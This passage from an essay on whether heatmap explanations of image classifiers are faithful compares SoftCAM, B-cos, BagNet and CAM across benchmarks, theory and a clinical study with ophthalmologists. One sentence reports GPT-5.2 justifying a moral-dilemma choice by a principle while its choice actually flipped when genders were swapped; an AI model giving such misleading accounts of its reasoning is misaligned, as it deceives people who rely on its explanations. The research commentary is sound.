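Hesse and colleagues didn't test SoftCAM, but a SoftCAM ResNet-50 without a penalty should score near Grad-CAM's 0.236, perhaps a little higher because it keeps the negative cells. Building the map into the network would still leave its score far below BagNet's.

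The benchmark makes scores from different networks comparable, but it doesn't separate the map's effect on a score from the network's. In the main ranking, the post-hoc maps come from an ordinary ResNet-50, while the B-cos and BagNet maps come from their own networks. Scores depend heavily on the network. Most post-hoc methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lower on a vision transformer, and their scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers. Removing the biases and the layers that normalise a network's values raised the scores. Maps from more accurate networks tended to score lower.

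Someone choosing a complete system can still use the figures as they stand, because the network and its map come together. But BagNet-33 is less accurate, at 68.4 per cent after the extra training, against 76.9 per cent for ResNet-50.

### Several maps of one network

Böhle and colleagues computed post-hoc maps on both their B-cos networks and the ordinary versions, a control that the SoftCAM comparison lacks. They scored all the maps with the grid pointing game, as Arya and colleagues did for a converted ResNet-18. The score is the share of a map's positive values that falls on the correct photograph in a grid. Böhle and colleagues used grids of nine photographs, so a uniform map would score 11 per cent.

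They made 500 such grids from photographs that the networks had classified correctly with high confidence. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for the built-in map and for Integrated Gradients. The first and third rows use the standard 90-epoch training, and the other two use 600 epochs.

| Network | Built-in B-cos map | Integrated Gradients, same B-cos network | Integrated Gradients, ordinary network |
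|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 86.2 | 45.2 | 27.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |

For the first ResNet-50, the B-cos network's built-in map scores 63 points higher than Integrated Gradients on the ordinary network. Changing the network accounts for 31 of those points, because Integrated Gradients scores that much higher on the B-cos version. The other 33 come from replacing Integrated Gradients with the built-in map (the parts don't sum to 63 because of rounding). Comparing only across networks would therefore make the built-in map's advantage look almost twice as large as it is.

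The built-in map still has an advantage over more than one post-hoc method. In their first B-cos paper, Böhle and colleagues compared it with several such methods on B-cos versions of four networks, and it beat all of them on every network. In the later tests, Grad-CAM also did well, though not as well as the built-in map. They note that Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network and gives a much coarser map.

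The grid pointing game is a better localisation test than comparing a map with a hand-drawn box. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a map that marks the tracks loses no points, since they are inside the train photograph. The test still assumes that the network takes its evidence for a class from the right photograph. If the lines of a bridge in the next photograph raise the score for "train", a faithful map marks the bridge and loses points, as Böhle and colleagues acknowledge. The scores of their B-cos maps improved when they kept only the strongest 2.5 per cent of pixels, even though the weaker contributions they dropped were part of the computation.

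The choice of photographs is another limitation. Hesse and colleagues warn about a similar choice in Böhle and colleagues' work on transformers, because the images that are easiest for a network to classify may not be typical.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

The benchmark by Hesse and colleagues also shows how much the choice of test matters when the network design stays the same. They scored post-hoc methods for ResNet-50 on four tests, and higher is better in every column below. The RISE method covers a picture with many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score for the masked picture.

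| Method | Deleting patches cumulatively | Deleting single patches, no extra training | Deleting single patches, with extra training | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.528 | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.559 |
| LayerCAM | 0.523 | 0.302 | 0.192 | 0.554 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Integrated Gradients, from a constant colour | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
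| Integrated Gradients, from random pixels | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |

Grad-CAM leads the first two columns. Integrated Gradients starting from random pixels overtakes it once the network has been trained on images with blank patches. Some of Grad-CAM's lead in the second column therefore seems to come from how a network without that training responds to blank patches.

The last column comes from *FunnyBirds* (2023), an earlier dataset by Hesse and colleagues. Its birds are artificial, so a researcher can remove a beak or a wing without leaving a blank square. According to Domeniconi and colleagues, its score averages three measures. Completeness measures whether a map highlights the parts the network needs, and correctness measures whether the importance of each part matches the effect of removing it. Contrastivity measures whether the map shifts to the right parts when the user asks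 about another class. Integrated Gradients from a constant colour came first here, although it was last of these six when Hesse and colleagues deleted patches cumulatively. But all the FunnyBirds scores in their comparison lie between 0.48 and 0.59, so the order may not mean much.

The tests even give conflicting results on whether the sign of a map's values matters. Ignoring the signs raised the score of Integrated Gradients from random pixels from 0.198 to 0.273 when Hesse and colleagues deleted patches cumulatively, but lowered it from 0.255 to 0.125 when they deleted single patches after the extra training. They traced some of this conflict to the way researchers usually run cumulative deletion, computing the map once for the complete picture and still using it after most of the picture has gone. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every step, the version with signs did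 better. The question of signs also matters for class activation maps, because Grad-CAM discards its negative cells before scoring.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the measures themselves, partly by feeding them worthless maps. One had the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map only dims it, so the network still recognises the object, and the average drop was about as good as for real heatmaps. A map of all ones does even better, because it leaves the photograph unchanged. (Their printed formula for average drop divides by the probability for the masked picture. This is presumably a slip, because the drop could then exceed 100 per cent.)

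Combining average drop with other measures didn't solve the problem. The composite score ADCC also rewards maps that are dark overall and maps that stay the same when recomputed on the masked picture. If dimming doesn't affect the network, the worthless map has a drop of 0, an average brightness of 0.5 and perfect stability. Its ADCC is the harmonic mean of 1, 0.5 and 1, which is 0.75.

To find out which measures are reliable, Domeniconi and colleagues then made images for which they knew what a heatmap should highlight. They placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained four networks to name the shapes. Every class had the same range of backgrounds, so the networks could not use the background to identify the shape, and they reached about 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers scored ten heatmap methods with each measure and checked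 how well the scores agreed with the overlap between the heatmaps and the shapes. Average drop, which many papers on class activation maps report, agreed least, both here and on FunnyBirds.

A measure called ROAD did much better. It removes the most important pixels in one run and the least important in another, fills the gaps by blending in the surrounding pixels, and compares the results. Domeniconi and colleagues also proposed a composite measure, ARCC, which replaces average drop in ADCC with ROAD. ARCC agreed best with the known shapes, and it agreed with FunnyBirds about as well as ROAD did.

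The case for ARCC is weaker than the case for ROAD, because ARCC gives compact maps higher scores. This helps on the test pictures, where the shapes are often small, but it would lower the score of a faithful map if the network used most of the image. The ground truth is also uncertain, because a network could tell a triangle from a circle by its corners alone. A map that marked only the corners would then be faithful but would overlap poorly with the whole shape.

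The methods' ARCC rankings change from one network to the next. DeepLift, an older method that traces differences from a reference picture back through the network, had the highest score of the ten methods on VGG-11 (0.54) and the lowest on the transformer Swin-Tiny (0.07).

In a study of sign language recognition, the more compact maps were less faithful. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs. Grad-CAM++ highlighted tight patches around the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little of its surroundings. Ahmed and Syfullah tested both methods on 200 images, with a random pixel order as a control.

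| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |

Grad-CAM scored best on every measure. Its large lead in average drop is the least convincing part of the result, because any map that leaves more of the picture visible tends to do better on that measure. But Grad-CAM also did better on deletion and insertion, which depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. All the maps come from one network, so a difference between networks can't explain the result. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, so a map confined to the fingers leaves out some of that evidence.

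Sparse SoftCAM's maps are compact too, but there the penalty changes the network along with the map.

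## Whether an explanation can be the computation itself

One argument for SoftCAM is that the network averages its evidence map to get the logit, so the map is always consistent with the answer. If that is enough to make a map faithful, its rank in a deletion benchmark hardly matters.

There are two main objections. One is that a complete and exact explanation of a network would be the network itself, which nobody can read. The other is that averaging is only the last step of the computation, so a map can describe that step exactly and leave everything before it unexplained.

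### A map that cannot disagree with the answer

Djoumessi and Berens compare SoftCAM with a linear model. A linear model of heart disease might add 0.05 to a patient's score for each year of age and 0.02 for each unit of blood pressure, so the patient can see how much age and blood pressure contributed. SoftCAM gives every cell of its map the same weight, so a cell with twice the score contributes twice as much to the logit. In the TTE-CAM paper, Djoumessi and Berens call networks of this kind faithful because they compute their predictions from the explanation.

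Rudin argues more generally that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is inaccurate for some inputs. Rudin therefore wants researchers to stop calling approximations of black boxes "explanations".

This argument suits a model made of three rules about age and earlier offences, because a judge who has the rules can apply them to the next defendant and get exactly the model's answer. But someone who has the evidence map for one chest X-ray can only average its 256 cells to recompute the logit for that X-ray, and can't work out anything for the next patient without running the backbone. The map therefore doesn't equal the model in Rudin's sense.

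CAM on a ResNet explains only the head, but every number in it is correct. It therefore differs from the imperfect imitations that Rudin mainly has in mind. An explanation can be exact while covering far less than the whole model.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) quantifies the tradeoff between using an interpretable model and explaining a black box. It builds a predictor from the explanations and checks how close that predictor comes to the black box. In one comparison, the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable model had 0.900. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.) The predictor built from explanations came close to the black box on the datasets studied, so the paper concludes that a user can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what the interpretable model would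 have shown.

The same paper warns that an explanation method could score well on prediction by spreading its content across forty features, which would make it unreadable and therefore useless in practice.

### Exact, complete and readable

Hesse and colleagues write that the exact explanation of a network is the network itself, so any explanation people can use is an approximation. They see no single correct answer to how simple that approximation should be, and they use this point to defend removing only one patch at a time in their benchmark.

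Selvaraju and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in the history of image recognition. In older software, people designed each stage by hand, so each stage had an intuitive meaning. Deep networks performed better but lacked those readable stages.

If this is right, a completely faithful explanation becomes harder to read as the network grows. ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million weights before its head. A printout of every weight, with instructions for combining them, would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but a radiologist couldn't use it.

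SoftCAM doesn't refute Hesse and colleagues, even though the 512 numbers in its two maps give the answer exactly. These evidence maps shorten the explanation by covering only one part of the network, which lets them be exact. An occlusion map shortens it by approximating the whole network, from pixels to score, with estimates of how much each patch matters.

A designer can also simplify the network until its complete description is short enough to read, as Rudin recommends. SoftCAM's lasso penalty helps a little by leaving the reader fewer cells to consider, but the backbone stays as complicated as before.

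### What comes before the map

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to think about how much of a network an evidence map covers. It divides an explanation into evidence and interpretation. Evidence is any information that comes from the model, such as its weights or gradients. An interpretation is a person's hypothesis about what the evidence means, and it may be wrong even when the evidence is accurate.

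They treat a model as a chain of steps. For step i, the explanatory potential εᵢ is how much of the step the evidence covers, and φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes that step. They suggest that the faithfulness of the whole explanation could be:

Φ = Σᵢ εᵢ × φᵢ

A SoftCAM map explains the last step of the computation very well and the earlier steps little or not at all. For attention and Grad-CAM, Rizzo and colleagues relate explanatory potential to the share of the model's parameters that the evidence involves. With two classes, the head of a SoftCAM ResNet-50 has 4,098 parameters, or about 0.02 per cent of the total. By layer count, the head is one of 50, or 2 per cent. Both measures are crude, and Rizzo and colleagues say that no existing metric can quantify explainability, but both show that the evidence map directly describes only a small part of the network.

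The comparison with a linear model also fails. Rizzo and colleagues agree that the weights of a linear regression describe the whole model, and a patient already knows what inputs such as age and blood pressure mean. SoftCAM instead adds up cell scores, each computed by dozens of layers. Knowing that a cell contributed 3 to the total doesn't tell us what its score represents.

Rizzo and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes zebras from salmon. It could use anatomy, such as stripes and gills, or surroundings, such as grassland and rivers. An evidence map can help to show which it uses if the map's cells stand for the patches beneath them, because the animal and the grass are in different places. But if the bright cells are over the zebra's flank, the map can't show whether the network responded to the stripes, the colours or the outline, since all three are in the same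 place. Similarly, bright cells over the rails in a train photograph could reflect a response to shiny metal, parallel lines or gravel.

Location is still useful, especially to someone who can judge what is there. An ophthalmologist who sees a bright cell over a small haemorrhage can reasonably guess the cause. But that guess is the doctor's interpretation, and it can be wrong even though the network averages the map.

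### Editing one cell

Claims that a built-in map is faithful by design tend to combine two properties. A map has a causal role if the network uses it to compute the answer, and it is informative if its numbers correctly describe the computation. CAM on a ResNet is informative but has no causal role, so comparing it with a built-in map of the same network can show what the causal role adds.

In the earlier example with four cells, the built-in map for "train" was 4.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 0.5, and the logit was their mean, 0.5. Suppose a user decides that the evidence in the top-left cell shouldn't count, and lowers that cell by 4. The network averages the edited map and gets a logit of −0.5.

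The CAM of the ordinary version of this network was 4, −2, −2 and 0. Changing the 4 to 0 does not affect the logit, because the network never uses the CAM. The built-in map therefore has a causal role that the CAM lacks.

However, the CAM correctly predicts the effect of removing the same evidence inside the ordinary network. Its top-left value of 4, divided by the four cells, gives a predicted fall of 1 in the logit. Setting the top-left value of the first feature map to zero lowers that map's mean from 1 to 0, and the logit falls by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. The two maps give a reader the same information about the computation, even though the ordinary network doesn't compute its logit from the CAM.

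Moving the map into the forward pass therefore adds a guarantee but doesn't make the description more accurate. The guarantee has some value because separate explanation software can go wrong. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* describes a case in which the obvious way to read the software's output reversed every local model, so that each predicted the opposite of what the black box did.

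Djoumessi and Berens say that TTE-CAM's contribution is to make the map part of the prediction, not to locate evidence better than CAM does. But that guarantee ends at the layer that produces the map, so software that enlarges, clips and colours the map can still introduce errors before a doctor sees it.

Editing could let a doctor cross out the cells over a pen mark on an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis stays the same. Djoumessi and Berens mention such interventions as future work. A doctor could do the same with an ordinary ResNet by subtracting those cells' contributions from the logit. In either case, removing the cells' scores may not remove all of the pen mark's influence, because the backbone can spread it to other cells.

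Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs also treat being part of the computation as only one of several requirements. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), they built a language model meant to satisfy five conditions. The table applies these conditions to an unpenalised SoftCAM ResNet and to CAM on an ordinary ResNet with the same weights.

| Condition | What it requires | SoftCAM | CAM |
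|---|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantities in the explanation are part of the computation | Yes | No, although the feature maps and weights behind it are |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | Exactly, for a change to a cell | Exactly, for the same change to the feature maps |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for such changes | Little concern for cells, because only averaging follows; not guaranteed for masked pixels | The same |
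| Interpretation | A description in words correctly states what each quantity encodes | Missing | Missing |
| Coverage | The quantities account for a stated share of the output | The whole logit | The whole logit except the bias |

The two maps differ mainly in whether they are native to the model, and neither has an interpretation. Madsen and colleagues describe a quantity labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The explanation may correctly predict what happens when someone changes the quantity, but the label is incomplete. Similarly, a heatmap cell over a lung might encode both signs of pneumonia and the type of X-ray machine, and a doctor who took it as evidence of pneumonia alone would misunderstand an accurate number.

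### Reflecting the process or predicting behaviour

Whether an evidence map is faithful also depends on how faithfulness is defined. Rizzo and colleagues quote Jacovi and Goldberg, who define it as accurately representing the causal chain by which a model makes its decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it improves an observer's predictions of what the model will do with similar inputs.

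They tested written explanations from 18 language models. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Another language model, acting as the observer, then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, called normalised simulatability gain, is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

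NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. But about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observer models made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

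An explanation can meet the predictive definition without reflecting how the model computes its output. Rudin imagines an explanation model that imitates a program for predicting arrests, and whose explanation for a predicted arrest is "because they are black". In the datasets Rudin discusses, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a rule based on race could imitate the program fairly well even if the program never used race.

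An evidence map can fail in the opposite way, by giving the exact cell scores from which a network computed its logit without showing which visual features produced them. Suppose two SoftCAM networks produce identical maps for a photograph of a train, with the brightest cells over the rails, but one network responds to the shine of the metal and the other to the parallel lines. If the same scene had rusty rails, the first network's logit would fall a long way and the second's would hardly change. An observer couldn't predict this difference from the maps, because they are identical.

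The maps would help more if the related photograph had no rails. The observer could then reasonably expect both logits to fall, provided the bright cells depended on the rails. The result of a predictive test therefore depends on which related inputs the researcher chooses, and Mayne and colleagues say the validity of their own measure depends on this choice. Their inputs were descriptions of patients, employees and similar cases that differed in only a few features, so their numbers can't be applied to heatmaps.

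Under the process definition, an evidence map is completely faithful only if "the causal chain" begins at the last layer. But the chain presumably includes the backbone, which the map leaves out, so this definition probably doesn't support the claim that evidence maps are faithful by definition.

### The theorem about simple functions

Djoumessi and Berens also cite a mathematical result against post-hoc methods. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether a user can learn anything substantial about a model from an explanation of one decision. They begin with the trivial explanation that repeats the model's output, which is perfectly faithful but from which nobody learns anything.

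Their definition of an informative explanation starts with a family F of functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows. The user first learns the model's output for an input x₀, which rules out every function that gives a different output there and leaves the family F_predict. The user then gets the explanation, which rules out every function that would have a different explanation at x₀ and leaves a smaller family, F_explain.

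Ruling out a few functions isn't enough, because the remaining ones might still behave in almost any way on other inputs. Günther and colleagues therefore compare how flexible the two families are. They draw n random inputs, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and ask how well the best function in the family can match those meaningless labels. The average result is called the Rademacher complexity:

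Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because there may be no single best function.) An explanation is informative if it lowers this number:

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

If the user knows that the model is linear, its gradient is highly informative, because the output and gradient at one point completely determine a linear function.

If the user knows only that the model is close to linear and may have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at x₀ could come entirely from a wiggle. To prove that the gradient is uninformative in this case, Günther and colleagues take a function that matches the coin-toss labels as well as possible and alter it only in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀, until its gradient there equals the given one. The change doesn't reach any of the n random inputs, so the altered function matches their labels just as well. Learning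 the gradient therefore doesn't make the family any less flexible.

They prove similar results for several kinds of explanation. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, but informative if the user knows that the gradients are limited in size and can't change too quickly. SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the input features, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth, given enough random inputs. A developer can also make a gradient informative by guaranteeing that the explanation changes slowly around x₀, as long as the model's gradients are limited in size.

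The title of Günther and colleagues' paper is broader than its theorems. They describe the general claim as a conjecture and the paper as a first version of a proof, and some of their results are exceptions to the title. For example, an explanation that gives the nearest input with a different label is informative even when the model could be any continuous function, because every closer input must have the same label as the original. Practical algorithms don't find the nearest such input, however, so they don't provide this guarantee.

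Under this definition, an explanation is informative only if it restricts what the model might do on other inputs. A patient who wants to know why a network flagged one X-ray might be satisfied with less. Günther and colleagues reply to this objection that nobody can properly judge an explanation method from a single explanation. They also find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single decisions could be adequate under the EU's AI Act, unless the developer guarantees that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable.

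The argument seems to apply to self-explaining classifiers too. Günther and colleagues don't discuss evidence maps, but their construction extends to them quite naturally. Suppose a user knows only that some continuous backbone produces a grid and that the network averages it. Take such a network that matches coin-toss labels on other images. Someone could alter its backbone in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained image so that it produced the given map there, without changing the network's answers for the other images. The evidence map would be as uninformative as the gradient was, even though the network computes its answer from the map.

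BagNet adds up the scores of small patches. Günther and colleagues have a closely related result for additive models, which add up separate functions of each input feature. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution in such a model, minus its average, but is still uninformative if each function can be a decision tree of unlimited depth. By analogy, BagNet's exact patch scores reveal little about other photographs if the function that scores the patches can be arbitrarily complicated. The map would be more useful if similar patches were guaranteed to get similar scores.

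Before seeing any map, a user who knows that a classifier is a BagNet can tell from its design that it does not compute any function that compares distant parts of an image.

The theorem doesn't prove that heatmaps of actual networks are uninformative, because a trained network such as ResNet-50 has a fixed number of weights and isn't an arbitrary continuous function. Günther and colleagues point to research showing that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, which is close to the condition under which gradients become informative. The theorem is a good reason to ask developers what they can guarantee about a network's smoothness, but it gives little reason to prefer SoftCAM to CAM, since the argument applies equally to both.

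### What doctors gain from a map

A map that explains little about the backbone might still help a doctor make better decisions. Djoumessi and Berens cite two evaluations of post-hoc maps in medical imaging, by Arun and colleagues (2021) and Saporta and colleagues (2022), as evidence that such maps may not reflect how a network reaches its decision. They also cite Arun and colleagues as evidence that post-hoc methods often locate diseased regions imprecisely. A map can localise poorly and still be faithful. If CAM on a pooled linear head localises poorly, an unpenalised SoftCAM map would too.

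*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a sparse BagNet with doctors. The 17 per cent gain in accuracy reported in the thesis on self-explaining models comes from this study. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, checked retina photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease under three conditions: without help, with the network's prediction and confidence, and with both of these plus up to 12 boxes around the patches with the highest evidence.

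Each condition used 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, eyes with mild disease and eyes with moderate disease. For each group of 20, the researchers chose 15 photographs that the network had classified correctly and 5 that it had misclassified. The network's accuracy on these photographs was therefore 75 per cent, compared with 90.6 per cent on the full test set.

| | No help | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
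|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Average time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The doctors' accuracy rose by 17.5 percentage points between the first condition and the last, but the prediction alone accounted for 14.7 of those points. The boxes added the other 2.8, or about 10 more correct answers out of 360. Djoumessi and colleagues describe this additional effect as small. Compared with the prediction alone, the boxes helped most for mild disease, adding 11.6 points, but even this difference wasn't statistically significant.

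One of the paper's statistical results is probably a misprint. The paper reports that adding the boxes produced a highly significant gain in accuracy for photographs the network had classified correctly (p < 0.0001), but practically no difference for those it had misclassified. The overall gain of about 10 answers is too small for both results to be true.

The boxes had a clearer effect on speed. Doctors took about a quarter less time with them than with the prediction alone, a highly significant difference. The method description doesn't mention randomising the order of the conditions. If the doctors went through them in the order of the table, practice could account for some of the gain, although they didn't get faster between the first condition and the second.

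The doctors were also faster with the boxes when the network had misclassified the photograph. This could be dangerous if doctors stopped searching once they had checked the boxes. The study found no loss of accuracy on these photographs, but it included only 15 of them in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss. The doctors' confidence in their own answers didn't change significantly under any condition.

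The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that boxes around suspicious patches save time, and weak evidence that they improve accuracy beyond what the prediction achieves. It can't show that the benefit depends on the network having computed its answer from the map, because doctors may have benefited simply from boxes that pointed to lesions. On 65 photographs with marked lesions, about 94 per cent of the boxes contained a lesion, compared with 66 per cent for boxes based on Guided Backpropagation and an ordinary ResNet-50. A separate program for finding lesions, unconnected to the classifier, might have saved doctors just as much time.

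In a smaller test in the same paper, clinicians supplied the interpretation that the map lacks. Djoumessi and colleagues showed two clinicians 30 photographs that the network had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased, with the boxes drawn in. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities of the kind found in diabetic eye disease, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis, so the clinicians could see a plausible reason for the network's mistake. This works for diseases with small, distinct lesions, but Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the explanations may be poor when lesions cover large parts of the retina.

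To test whether a built-in map has any special value for doctors, researchers would need to show them the same predictions with boxes from different sources, such as the sparse BagNet, a post-hoc method and an independent lesion detector. None of the three conditions in this study included boxes from a second source.
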